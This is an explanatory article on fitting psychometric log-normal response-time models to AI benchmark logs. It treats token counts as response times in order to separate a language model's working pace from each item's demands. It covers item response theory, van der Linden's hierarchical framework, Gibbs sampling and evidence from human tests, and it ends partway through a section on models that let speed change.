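# Separating a model's working pace from the demands of each item: log-normal response-time models and AI evaluation logs

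## What test logs and AI evaluation logs record

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental traits through tests. Its response-time models use the time a person takes on each test question to separate the person's speed from the time the question demands. Psychometricians built these models for tests that record a time with every answer, and AI evaluations now record something similar. When researchers run a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models, the log records, for each question, whether the answer was correct and how many tokens (words and word fragments) the model generated.

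Two models can earn the same score with very different amounts of text. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since extended to newer models, compares models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 84.5% correctly and used 28,582 tokens per question on average. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 83.0% correctly with 7,481 tokens, roughly a quarter as many. Du and colleagues picked questions on which models differ widely in token use, so the gap is probably wider than an ordinary benchmark would show. But the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) also found a large gap on its Intelligence Index, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 earned the same score with 27,000 and 78,000 output tokens per task, respectively.

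A high average token count can come from a slow model, meaning one that uses many tokens on a given question regardless of elapsed time, or from questions that take many tokens to answer. Opus 4.7 used 1,878 tokens per coding question and 11,406 per mathematics question, a sixfold difference within one model. On the same questions, it uses about a quarter as many tokens as the older model, but comparing its mathematics figure with the older model's coding figure of 7,187 would make Opus 4.7 look slower.

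People's response times can be misread in the same way. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, gives the example of two sums, 375 + 229 and a longer one that also includes 58 and 79. One examinee finishes the short sum in 9 seconds, and another finishes the long one in 13. The second examinee may well be the faster worker, because the long sum has more steps.

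### Item response theory

Psychometricians have a standard way out of the same difficulty with correctness. A raw score mixes how good the test taker is with how hard the questions were, and item response theory pulls these apart. An *item* is one question or task in a test or benchmark. A *respondent* is whoever answers the items, a person or an AI model under fixed settings. Each respondent gets one number, the *ability* θ. In the two-parameter model, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) traces to Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968, each item gets two numbers, a and b, and the chance of a correct answer is

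P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The *difficulty* b is the value of the ability θ at which a respondent has an even chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If an item has b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, a respondent with θ = 1.5 answers it correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), about 0.82, and a respondent with θ = −0.5 does so with probability 0.18. If a were only 0.5, the same two respondents would have chances of 0.62 and 0.38, so a correct answer would be much weaker evidence of high ability.

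A respondent's ability, θ, can't be observed directly. Once the item parameters are known, a fitting program finds the θ that makes the respondent's whole pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Correct answers on highly discriminating items raise the estimate the most. The zero of the scale is arbitrary. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, matters, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

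The model applies to AI with little adjustment. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats safe responses as correct answers and reports fits to eight benchmarks. Item discriminations differed roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests on all eight rejected the simpler one-parameter (Rasch) model, which gives every item the same discrimination. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark by one common criterion and on none by a stricter criterion.

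It is less settled whether one ability per model is enough. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) estimates a separate ability for each medical topic. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) keeps one overall number for each model but adds a term that allows particular items to be easier for particular models. A similar doubt will arise about whether one pace per model is enough. The two-parameter formula does not include time.

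### The log of a computerised test

For each person and item, a computerised test can record whether the person completed the item, whether the answer was correct, and the response time. Completion must be recorded separately because someone who runs out of time leaves no answer to mark.

van der Linden prints part of such a log: two college students' answers and times on the first 15 items of a test of quantitative and scientific proficiency. One student got 7 items right in 347 seconds altogether. The other got 8 right in 669 seconds, nearly twice as long for nearly the same score. The slower student took more time on 13 of the 15 items, which looks like a difference between the people. Both students also spent longest on items 7 and 10, which looks like a property of the items. The pattern is rough, though. On item 9 the slower student needed only 0.7 times as long as the quicker one,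 and on item 13 more than 8 times as long, 25 seconds against 3.

The time that an item demands is its *time intensity*, which van der Linden distinguishes from difficulty. Adding two more two-digit numbers to a sum makes it take longer, but hardly makes it harder for anyone who can add three-digit numbers. The two properties can still be correlated across items, sometimes closely. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of software and research tasks only from AI models' successes and failures, then compared it with the time that human experts take, using data from the evaluation group METR. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of that time. An evaluator with tasks like these could easily mistake one property for the other.

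### The log of an AI evaluation

A language model produces its response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything generated so far. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generation ends when the software picks a stop token, which marks the end of the response, so the length doesn't have to be set in advance. The token count is the number of steps the model took before stopping, and with random draws it can differ from run to run on the same item.

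Reasoning models generate working before their final answer. The tokens in the working are called *reasoning tokens*. OpenAI says a response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Its interface hides their text but reports their number, and OpenAI bills them as output.

The logs from Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are a good example of what evaluation logs record. For every item and every repeat of it, UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.log* lists the score, the token usage, the running time with and without certain waits, and any limit that halted the item. For each call to the model, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* lists the seconds elapsed, the total output tokens, an optional count of reasoning tokens, and the reason generation stopped.

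| | Computerised test | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right or wrong | Score on each run |
| Time | Response time | Latency of each model call; running time for the item |
| Length of the working | No direct record | Reasoning tokens, total output tokens |
| Unfinished work | Item completed or not | Stop reason; any limit that halted the item |
| Repeats of the same item | Rarely useful, because people remember | As many as the budget allows |

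Evaluators can run a model on the same item repeatedly to check how much its time varies by chance, because the model has no memory of an earlier attempt unless that exchange is in its input. Psychometricians can seldom check this for a person, who learns something from the first attempt.

Either latency or token counts could serve as response time. *Latency* is the wall-clock time from sending a request to receiving the complete response, and it depends on the provider's servers as well as on the model. Token counts don't depend on the servers, but different models split text into tokens differently. Du and colleagues ran several common tokenizers, the programs that split the text, over one model's complete output and found that the counts differed by at most 10%, which is too little to explain a fourfold gap. Their token counts cover the whole response up to the stop token, including both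 reasoning and answer, so they are not directly comparable with counts of reasoning tokens alone.

Many models also have an *effort setting*, which users can adjust to request more or less reasoning. In the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 4,692 tokens per item at medium effort and 13,271 at extra-high effort, and its accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. For measurement, GPT-5.5 at medium effort and GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort count as two respondents.

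The software also stops generation at a *token cap*, whether or not the model has answered. A response that hits a cap of 20,000 tokens appears in the log as 20,000, although it might have run to 21,000 or 90,000. The evaluator knows only that the response would have been longer, which statisticians call *censoring*. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the cap before any visible answer appears, in which case the cap also makes the accuracy record less reliable.

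*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that on the benchmark CogniLoad, OpenAI's o4-mini had an accuracy of 0.76 and averaged 6,232 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.75 and averaged 14,416. Gemini often ran out of its token budget, though it was usually right when it finished. With a larger budget, it would probably have averaged more tokens and perhaps been more accurate. An evaluator who ignored the stop reasons could therefore underestimate both its token use and its accuracy.

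### The log-normal distribution

Response times and token counts can't be negative, but it is always possible to spend longer on an item, so most values bunch together at the low end while a few are much larger. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is symmetric and describes such data badly, so analysts usually take logarithms of the values first. A quantity has a *log-normal distribution* if its logarithm has a normal one.

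Suppose a model's token counts on one item, over many runs, are log-normal with a median of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 0.69 on the scale of natural logarithms. Because exp(0.69) is about 2, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two. About two thirds of the runs will use between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and about 95% between 1,000 and 16,000. The mean is about 5,100, well above the median, because a few very long runs raise it. This is a reason for some caution with published averages, including the ones above.

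Logarithms also turn effects that multiply into effects that add. If one item needs three times as many steps as another, and one model writes four times as many tokens per step as another, the two effects together multiply the token count by twelve. On the log scale they add, since ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12. Van der Linden defines speed as the labour in an item divided by the time taken, so time is labour divided by speed. The log-normal response-time model starts from the logarithm of this ratio, which is log labour, a property of the item, minus log speed, a property of the respondent.

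Distributions other than the log-normal also have the right general shape. Rasch used the gamma distribution for reading times in 1960, and later researchers tried the Weibull. How well the log-normal fits token counts is an empirical question.

### One pace for every item

A psychometrician who gives each person a single speed assumes that the person works at about the same pace throughout the test. If the corresponding assumption holds for AI models, the ratio between two models' token counts should be the same on every item, long or short, apart from random variation. Anyone with the evaluation logs can check this.

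The subject averages reported by Du and colleagues allow a rough first comparison. Opus 4.6 used 3.8 times as many tokens as Opus 4.7 on coding, 4.5 times as many on science and 3.7 times as many on mathematics, so a single factor of about four describes that pair fairly well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort and GPT-5.4 at medium effort also had nearly equal scores, 82.5% and 82.0%, but their token ratio was 14 on coding, 21 on science and 34 on mathematics. Their overall ratio of 26 is nearly double the coding ratio and well below the mathematics ratio.

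These are means over 40 to 100 items in each subject, on a benchmark that favours items with a wide spread of token counts, and a few very long responses could distort any of them. We can't tell from them whether a single number can describe a model's pace across items, though the second pair gives enough reason to doubt it.

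## The log-normal response-time model and its link to ability

The log-normal response-time model is a psychometric model that represents a respondent's pace as a single number, so an analyst can fit it to a log and see where it fails. *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (van der Linden, 2006) developed it for people taking computerised tests. Like the two-parameter model of correctness, it has one parameter for each respondent and two for each item. A later extension links the two models.

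### The 2006 model

Let T_ij be the time that respondent i takes on item j, or the token count if the respondent is a language model. Then

ln T_ij ~ Normal(β_j − τ_i, 1/α_j²)

so the logarithm of the time varies around β_j − τ_i in a bell curve with variance 1/α_j².

The *speed* τ_i belongs to the respondent and has the same effect on every item. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding 0.69 to τ_i halves the respondent's typical time on each item. The *time intensity* β_j belongs to the item and equals the average log time of a respondent whose speed is zero. If β_j = 8.29, such a respondent uses a median of about 4,000 tokens, or exp(8.29), on the item.

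The third parameter, α_j, is the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the log times on the item. With α = 1.45, about two thirds of the counts fall within a factor of two of the median, as in the earlier log-normal example. With α = 2.9, about two thirds fall within a factor of 1.4. A count on an item with the higher α is better evidence of a respondent's speed, and it gets four times the weight in the estimate because the weight is proportional to α².

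Van der Linden fitted the formula to times from an adaptive test in the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. The fit was excellent, whereas a normal model could not reproduce the skew of the times. Forcing all items to share one α made the fit only slightly worse. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, van der Linden (2005) reports that the analysis used 48 items and 2,000 test takers, and considers the fit satisfactory even for the worst-fitting item. These checks mainly concern the shape of each item's time distribution, which could be right for every item even if some people sped up on one kind of item and slowed down on another.

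As with ability and difficulty, only the difference β − τ affects the predictions, so the data can't determine where zero speed lies. The usual fix is to set the respondents' mean speed to zero. A speed of +0.69 then means twice as fast as the group's average. This value changes if the group changes, but the difference between any two respondents' speeds stays the same.

Ability needs a second constraint, on its spread, because stretching the ability scale and shrinking every discrimination to match doesn't change the probability of a correct answer. Speed doesn't need this constraint because time is already measured in a unit. Changing that unit from tokens to thousands of tokens lowers every β by 6.91 and leaves every speed unchanged.

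### Recovering speed from a table of token counts

Suppose three language models, A, B and C, each answer three items. The table gives their token counts, with natural logarithms in brackets.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean log | Speed τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 (6.21) | 2,000 (7.60) | 8,000 (8.99) | 7.60 | +0.69 |
| B | 1,000 (6.91) | 4,000 (8.29) | 16,000 (9.68) | 8.29 | 0 |
| C | 2,000 (7.60) | 8,000 (8.99) | 32,000 (10.37) | 8.99 | −0.69 |
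| Mean log (= β) | 6.91 | 8.29 | 9.68 | 8.29 | |

The mean of each column is that item's time intensity, since the three speeds average to zero. Each model's speed is the grand mean, 8.29, minus the mean of its row. For A that is 8.29 − 7.60 = +0.69. The three time intensities and three speeds reproduce all nine counts. For A on item 3, β − τ = 9.68 − 0.69 = 8.99, and exp(8.99) is about 8,000.

Separating pace from item demands is most useful when respondents have answered different items. Suppose A had answered only items 2 and 3, and C only items 1 and 2. Both would have averaged 5,000 tokens per item and tied on a leaderboard of token use. An evaluator who already knew the time intensities from other runs could subtract each log token count from the item's β and average the differences for each respondent. The averages would again be +0.69 for A and −0.69 for C, which means C would use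 four times as many tokens as A on the same item.

Real logs never fit the formula exactly. Suppose C had used 64,000 tokens on item 3 instead of 32,000. The same averages now give C a speed of −0.85 and A a speed of +0.77, and the predicted count for C on item 3 is about 47,000. The gap between 47,000 and 64,000 could be chance. It could also be a *model-by-item interaction*, the part of a log token count that recurs on repeated runs but is not explained by the model's overall speed or the item's time intensity. One run per model and item is not enough to distinguish the two. The 2006 formula has no term for the interaction, so a fitting program would count it as random scatter and lower the α of item 3.

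### A separate slope for each item

Klein Entink, Fox and van der Linden (2009), in *A Multivariate Multilevel Approach to the Modeling of Accuracy and Speed*, relax the formula by letting speed matter more on some items than on others. In the notation used here, the mean log time becomes

β_j − φ_j τ_i

where φ_j is a positive slope for item j. Setting every φ to 1 gives back the 2006 model. If item 3 in the table had φ = 2, A would use a quarter of B's tokens on it instead of half, and the ratio between C and A would be 16 on that item against 4 on an item with φ = 1. Klein Entink and colleagues also require the slopes to multiply to 1, since otherwise an analyst could double all the slopes, halve all the speeds and predict the same times.

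A higher slope φ moves the typical times of fast and slow respondents further apart, whereas a higher discrimination α reduces the scatter around each respondent's typical time. In *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times*, Fox, Klotzke and Simsek (2023) consider it more natural to let the slope vary between items, because the effect of working faster probably depends on what the item requires.

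Becker and colleagues argued that the log-normal model almost never holds in practice because it lacks a separate slope for speed. Van der Linden, although a co-author of the 2009 paper, disagreed in *On the Choice of Parameters for the Lognormal Model for Response Times* (2024). He replied that the model already has the equivalent of a slope in α, and that adding another spoils the interpretation of speed and labour. The second point is stronger. In the original model, time is the item's labour divided by the respondent's speed. With the extra slope, time is labour divided by speed raised to a power that varies by item, so a statement such as "A is twice as fast as B" no longer holds for the whole test. The first point doesn't help an evaluator whose token ratios differ between items, because α changes only the scatter.

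Even with slopes, the formula lets the ratio between two respondents vary in only one pattern. Items with a high φ must widen the gap between every pair of respondents, and the faster of two respondents must be faster on every item. As a rough illustration, the token ratio between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 more than doubled from coding to mathematics in the OckBench averages. A steeper slope for mathematics doesn't explain this, because it would also have raised the ratio between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from 3.8 to about 6, and that ratio hardly changed.

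### Adding ability: the 2007 framework

Earlier psychometricians who modelled times and answers together usually put both into a single formula. In Roskam's 1987 model, the chance of a correct answer depends on θ + ln t − b, where t is the time spent, so more time always compensates for a harder item. A respondent with θ − b = −3 has a 5% chance after one unit of time, 50% after 20 units and 95% after about 400, and the chance keeps rising towards 100%. Thissen's 1983 model includes ability in the formula for time, with a coefficient that gives abler people shorter expected times when it is positive.

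In *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, van der Linden (2007) presents a two-level framework that uses separate formulas for accuracy and response time and links only their parameters.

Level one describes one respondent on one item, with a model for correctness and a model for time. For correctness van der Linden uses

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) Φ(a(θ − b))

where c is the chance of success by guessing and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve in the two-parameter model. For time, the choice is the 2006 formula. Ability appears only in the first model and speed only in the second. An analyst can replace either one without touching the other, for instance with a model for partial credit if the items have more than two possible scores.

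The second level describes how the parameters vary together. Across respondents, ability and speed follow a joint normal distribution. Both have a mean of zero and ability has a variance of 1, while the variance of speed and its covariance with ability are estimated from the data. Across items, the five parameters a, b, c, α and β follow another joint normal distribution with its own means, variances and covariances, including the covariance between difficulty (b) and time intensity (β).

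Because the model treats ability and speed as jointly distributed, response times can improve the estimate of ability. Suppose the correlation between the two is ρ and someone's speed is one standard deviation above the mean. Before seeing any answers, the best guess of that person's ability is ρ standard deviations above the mean, with a variance of 1 − ρ² instead of 1. With ρ = 0.3 the variance falls by only 9%, and with ρ = −0.65 by 42%. As Klein Entink and colleagues point out, if the correlation is positive and two people give the same pattern of answers, the faster one gets the higher ability estimate. If the correlation is negative, the slower one does. The adjustment comes from the other respondents in the data, so for language models it would depend on which models the evaluator had included.

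*An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* calls the framework useful for measurement but not a model of the response process. The framework does not describe how a respondent reaches an answer or decides to stop working on one.

### Estimation by Gibbs sampling

The framework is difficult to fit because the analyst starts without knowing either the respondents' speeds or the items' time intensities, and each would be easy to calculate if the other were known. Van der Linden uses a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst chooses prior distributions for the unknown quantities and updates them with the data. The result is a *posterior distribution*, which gives the plausibility of every combination of values.

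No simple formula exists for this posterior, so a *Gibbs sampler* draws values from it. The program starts with rough guesses for everything. It then draws new values for one block of parameters while holding all the others at their current values, moves to the next block, and continues until it has updated them all. Van der Linden sets out ten steps for each cycle:

1. Two steps fill in hidden quantities behind each answer: a continuous score that produces right or wrong, and whether the respondent knew the answer or guessed.
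2. Three steps draw the abilities, the discriminations and difficulties, and the guessing parameters.
3. Three more draw the speeds, the time intensities and the α values.
4. The last two draw the means and covariances of the level-two distributions.

The step for speed shows how the levels combine. Suppose that, for model A from the table, the current values are the three β's found there, α = 2 for every item, and a level-two distribution for A's speed with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Each item contributes a precision of α² = 4, so the three items together contribute 12, and the speed estimated from them is 0.69. Level two contributes a precision of 1/0.25 = 4. The precision-weighted average is (12 × 0.69 + 4 × 0)/16 = 0.52, and the program draws A's new speed from a normal distribution with mean 0.52 and standard deviation 0.25. With 100 such items instead of three, level two would have little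 effect and the mean would be about 0.69.

After many cycles, the draws settle into the posterior distribution. The analyst discards the early draws, then uses the average of the rest as the estimate and their spread as its uncertainty. Klein Entink and colleagues tested a sampler of this kind on simulated answers and times for 1,000 people and 20 items. They ran 50,000 cycles, dropped the first 5,000, and estimated the covariance between ability and speed at 0.55, compared with a true value of 0.50. Fox and colleagues describe LNIRT, a free package that runs the procedure in the statistical language R.

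### Hard items and long items

Difficulty and time intensity are separate parameters, so an item can be high on one and low on the other. A question about the birthplace of an obscure composer is hard but quick to answer, because most people don't know the answer and those who do can give it at once. Adding up sixty small numbers is easy but takes a long time.

Van der Linden explains that an item's time intensity reflects the total amount of processing its steps require, while its difficulty depends mostly on the most demanding step. The two are harder to separate when every step carries some risk of error, because longer items are then also more difficult. If each of 60 additions in a column goes wrong with probability 0.005, the chance of getting the whole column right is 0.74. With 200 additions, it is 0.37.

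How closely the two properties go together depends on the test. Van der Linden lists correlations from several applications of the framework:

| Test | Ability with speed, across people | Difficulty with time intensity, across items |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Armed Services battery | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Uniform CPA Exam (accountancy) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Graduate Management Admission Test, quantitative | −0.25 | −0.33 |
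| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Harder items usually take longer, but on the management test they took less time. Even with a correlation of 0.65, difficulty accounts for only 42% of the variation in time intensity, so an evaluator can't determine one from the other.

Raw times on the arithmetic test were also misleading. Van der Linden reports that more able people spent substantially more time on the test, although ability and speed were practically uncorrelated. The test was adaptive, so the software gave harder items to people who were doing well, and those items also took longer.

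Differences between items can create correlations even between two people who never met. In the log of two college students described earlier, the students' times correlate at 0.89 across the 15 items. The correctness of each student's answers also correlates with the other student's times, at 0.27 and 0.21. Van der Linden attributes this to the items, since the harder ones tended to take longer for both students. With 15 items, correlations as small as the last two could easily be chance, but differences between items do produce correlations of this kind. A correlation between token counts and errors across a benchmark can arise in the same way.

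### What happens when one respondent slows down

The *speed-accuracy trade-off* is the loss of accuracy when the same respondent works faster. The correlation between ability and speed across respondents gives no information about this trade-off.

Suppose that models A, B and C have speeds of +0.69, 0 and −0.69 and abilities of 1, 0 and −1, so that speed and ability are perfectly positively correlated across the models. Now an evaluator makes A reason for twice as long, which lowers its speed to 0. A's ability may well rise, perhaps to 1.4, because of the extra reasoning. It might also stay at 1, or fall to 0 to match B's, as the correlation across models would suggest. The original data are equally consistent with all three outcomes, because they contain only one combination of speed and ability for each model.

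Van der Linden draws the trade-off between speed and ability as a separate curve, θ = θ(τ), for each person. Ability falls along the curve as speed rises, and a more able person has a higher curve. During a test each person settles at one speed, so the answers measure only their ability at that speed. The curve is an upper limit. Someone with little motivation can be both slower and less accurate than they could be, so a slower respondent isn't necessarily more careful.

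The correlation across people depends on where each person has settled on their curve and on how high the curves lie. It ranged from −0.65 to 0.30 in the applications van der Linden reviews, which include a science assessment and a personality questionnaire as well as the tests above. Van der Linden suggests that abler people manage their time better, so they speed up when the limit is tight and slow down when there is plenty of time. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* instead attributes the differences to the kind of task. People who have automated a task through practice are both faster and more often right, whereas on tasks that require deliberate work, those who give up early are fast and wrong. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires an individual's curve to have a particular slope.

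Researchers still confuse differences between people with the speed-accuracy trade-off within a person. *Generalized Latent Variable Models for Location, Scale, and Shape parameters* reports that more able test takers in the international school survey PISA 2018 generally took longer (a correlation of magnitude 0.28), and describes this as consistent with the trade-off. The result would be equally consistent with no trade-off.

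A researcher needs to observe a respondent at several speeds to find the slope of that respondent's curve. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, Krause and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Experimenters can change the time limit. They can also group people by an outside measure of proficiency, such as chess ratings, and treat each group as if its members shared one curve. Or they can use changes of pace during a test. Mutak and colleagues use this third method and find that working faster doesn't go with lower ability for everyone. The first method is much easier with language models, because an evaluator can change the effort setting and run the same items again. The medium and extra-high settings of GPT-5.5 on OckBench are two points on one such curve.

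A test score reflects ability at the speed the respondent chose, which psychometricians call *effective ability*. Two people's scores are directly comparable only if they worked at the same speed. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* proposes that a timed test should define the ability it measures at a stated target speed, for example the speed at which a person has a 90% chance of finishing. A benchmark would come close to this definition if it fixed a token budget and told the models about it. When each developer chooses the effort setting, the benchmark compares models working at different speeds, each with its own trade-off between speed and ability.

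### Stable speed and conditional independence

*Stable speed* is the assumption that one value of τ describes a respondent on every item. In the 2006 model, each log time is β_j − τ_i plus a random deviation with a mean of zero for every respondent-item pair. The expected log times of any two respondents therefore differ on every item by the difference between their speeds, which gives the constant ratio described earlier.

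Only systematic changes in speed violate the assumption that speed is constant. For example, a person may slow down from fatigue, or a language model may use fewer tokens than expected on algebra and more than expected on geometry. Random variation is compatible with the assumption, so if model B uses 2,500 tokens on one run of an item and 7,000 on the next, its speed may still be constant. Fatigue can't affect a language model that starts each item with an empty context, so in benchmark logs the serious threat to the assumption is the kind of item, not its position in the test.

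Van der Linden defends the assumption of stable speed by noting that item response models with one ability per person have long fit real tests. If speed determines ability along the curve, a person whose speed changed during the test would also change in ability, and those models would not fit. This argument works only where the curve is steep. On a flat stretch, a respondent could double or halve the time on some items with no visible effect on the answers, so a good fit to the answers is weak evidence of stable speed. Van der Linden recommends assuming constant speed and then checking the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted log times, for violations.

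The other main assumption is *conditional independence*: time and correctness on an item are unrelated once ability, speed and the item's parameters are known. If x stands for correctness and t for time, the joint probability is a product:

p(x, t | θ, τ) = p(x | θ) × p(t | τ)

*Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* explains that this formula combines three conditions. Correctness doesn't depend on speed once ability is known, response time doesn't depend on ability once speed is known, and response time and correctness don't depend on each other once both traits are known. The framework also requires items to be independent, so an unusually long time on one item doesn't predict a long time on another.

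The trade-off, in which people who take longer make fewer errors, is compatible with conditional independence because it concerns the choice of a speed, and conditional independence applies once that speed is chosen. Suppose an evaluator runs model B on item 3 two hundred times at one effort setting and splits the runs into the shorter and the longer half. Under conditional independence, both halves contain the same proportion of correct answers, apart from chance. A higher effort setting could still raise that proportion in both halves.

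Good fit of both the model for correctness and the model for time doesn't quite establish conditional independence, though van der Linden offers what he calls a heuristic argument that it does. He reasons that if both models fit, their parameters have captured everything about the person that matters, so no further link between correctness and time remains. But suppose the shorter half of model B's runs is right 90% of the time and the longer half 50%, perhaps because a wrong turn both lengthens the working and spoils the answer. The overall accuracy is 70%, and the log token counts can still follow a normal distribution. Each model then fits its own data even though conditional independence is false.

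Stable speed and conditional independence can also fail separately. A respondent who speeds up near the end of a test violates stable speed, but the time and the answer on each item may still be independent given the speed at that moment. In the example of the wrong turns, model B could work at the same speed on every item and still violate conditional independence.

### Labour, time and tokens

The 2006 paper presented the log-normal mainly as a flexible curve for skewed times. Three years later, van der Linden derived the same formula by defining speed as labour divided by time, by analogy with distance divided by time in physics. If β is log labour and τ is log speed, then ln t = β − τ. Because times vary by chance, van der Linden treats this as an equation for the expected log time. Adding a normally distributed deviation gives the 2006 model.

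The model estimates an item's labour only from respondents' times, and the estimate depends on assuming that labour is the same for everyone who attempts the item. This is a simplification even for people. Asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100, one student performs 99 additions and another multiplies 50 by 101. The second student finishes sooner by taking fewer steps, but the model counts the time saved as higher speed, even though the student may have carried out each step at an ordinary pace.

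With people, the log contains no count of the steps, so the two sources of speed stay mixed. A language model's log does contain something like one, the token count, which is closer to the labour that the model actually expended than to the time it took. If an analyst puts token counts into the formula in place of times, τ becomes

τ = ln(labour the item requires) − ln(labour the model expended)

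Here τ measures economy, so a model with a high τ finishes its response in fewer steps than other models need on the same items, whether it produces those steps quickly or slowly.

Excluding waiting time, latency is the token count multiplied by the average time per token. On the log scale, speed measured from latency is therefore economy plus the log of the generation rate. A model that uses 8,000 tokens at 200 tokens per second and one that uses 2,000 tokens at 50 per second both finish in 40 seconds, so they have equal speeds when measured by latency, even though the first uses four times as many tokens. Latency matters to a user who is waiting, but a researcher studying how the models reason would want the token counts, since the generation rate depends heavily on hardware.

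The estimate of τ uses every response, right or wrong, so a model that stops after 50 tokens without solving the item looks extremely economical. The labour that an item "requires" is only an average over the models in the data, so if all of them write more than necessary, the estimate includes the excess.

The assumption of constant speed across items is harder to meet when τ measures economy. A fixed generation rate would scale the time on every item by the same factor, as the log-normal model requires. Economy depends on knowing a short route to the answer, which a model may have for some kinds of problem but not others. Economy is also hard to separate from ability, because knowing a good method both shortens the working and makes a correct answer more likely. The framework allows the two traits to be correlated across models, but it has no parameter for a model whose economy varies by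 subject.

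## Whether people keep a constant speed: evidence from human tests

People's response times don't exactly fit a formula that assumes a constant speed either. To judge how badly language models depart from the formula, we first need to know how far people depart from it on the kind of test it was made for.

In van der Linden's 2006 analysis of the adaptive Armed Services test, the log-normal curve fit the response times closely, but a normal curve did not. A harder test is to compare the log-normal with other models on responses that none of them has seen. Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, did this with 500 Canadian students who answered 12 mathematics items in PISA 2018. They fitted five joint models of answers and times, hid two or three items per student in each round, and predicted the hidden answers and times from the student's other items.

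The hierarchical framework predicted better than the four other models in every round. This model, published twenty years earlier, combines the two-parameter model for answers with the 2006 formula for times and assumes one speed per person. On average, it gave the observed answer and time about 9% more probability than the runner-up did, a new model that Majumdar and Bhaktha propose. More than half of that lead came from one group of three hidden responses, which included a time of under a second, so the two models are close in predictive accuracy.

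A model can predict well even if its assumptions are false. The 2006 formula assumes that log times on an item have the same symmetric spread for fast and slow respondents. In another analysis of PISA 2018, *Generalized Latent Variable Models for Location, Scale, and Shape parameters* reports that the spread changed with speed on five items and the skew changed with speed on seven.

### Links between time and correctness that remain

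Conditional independence fails more visibly. Let δ be the difference in mean log time between correct and incorrect answers to an item, among people of equal speed. Under conditional independence, δ is zero. A Lagrange multiplier test fits only the model with δ fixed at zero, then calculates how quickly the fit would improve as δ moved away from zero. A rapid improvement is evidence against conditional independence.

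*Statistical Tests of Conditional Independence Between Responses and/or Response Times* (van der Linden and Glas, 2010) presents tests of this kind and reports violations on 56 of 96 items from large computerised tests. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would produce about five. *A test for conditional independence between response time and accuracy* (2016) introduces a procedure that compares whole distributions of times. The procedure flagged 25 of 30 items on a secondary-school arithmetic test. These counts don't measure how large the violations are, because a test with enough respondents will detect even a tiny one.

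The psychometrician Maria Bolsinova and colleagues estimated the size by putting the leftover time back into the formula for correctness. For each response they calculate

z = α(ln t − β + τ)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the log time exceeds what the person's speed and the item's time intensity predict. The item's easiness then becomes e₀ + e₁z, and its discrimination may also rise or fall with z. If e₁ is negative, unusually slow answers are less often correct.

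Bolsinova and colleagues applied this to 1,000 graduating business students and 49 multiple-choice items. The average e₁ was −0.21. For a student of average ability on a typical item, the chance of a correct answer was about 54% at the expected pace and 49% when the answer took one standard deviation longer. The item's discrimination was about a quarter lower for the slower answer, which made that answer weaker evidence of ability.

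Those averages combine opposite effects, since slow answers were less accurate on easy items and more accurate on very hard ones. The correlation between speed and ability across students was only −0.09, so an analyst who looked at that figure alone would have concluded that time and accuracy were almost unrelated.

Differences in method are a more likely explanation for most of this than the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which would make slower answers more accurate. A student who remembers a formula answers quickly and correctly, while one who has to reconstruct it takes longer and may make a mistake. *The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance* also attributes such residual patterns to students who change speed or strategy between items, and calls the assumption of no within-person variation too restrictive in practice.

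Some of the remaining dependence is specific to particular pairs of people and items. *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* places people and items on a shared map and lets the distance between them affect the response. The LSIRM analysis of benchmarks described earlier similarly maps language models and items together. The estimated weight of distance in the human tests was between 1.1 and 1.5 for verbal analogies, pattern matrices and the Amsterdam Chess Test, with uncertainty intervals well above zero. An interaction between respondents and items would therefore not, by itself, distinguish language models from people.

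### Letting speed change

All of these models keep one speed per person and look for trouble in what is left over. Fox and Marianti (2016) instead gave each person a starting speed τ₀ and a rate of change τ₁. Mutak and colleagues write their model as

ln T_ij ~ Normal(β_j − (τ₀ᵢ + τ₁ᵢX_ij), σ²)

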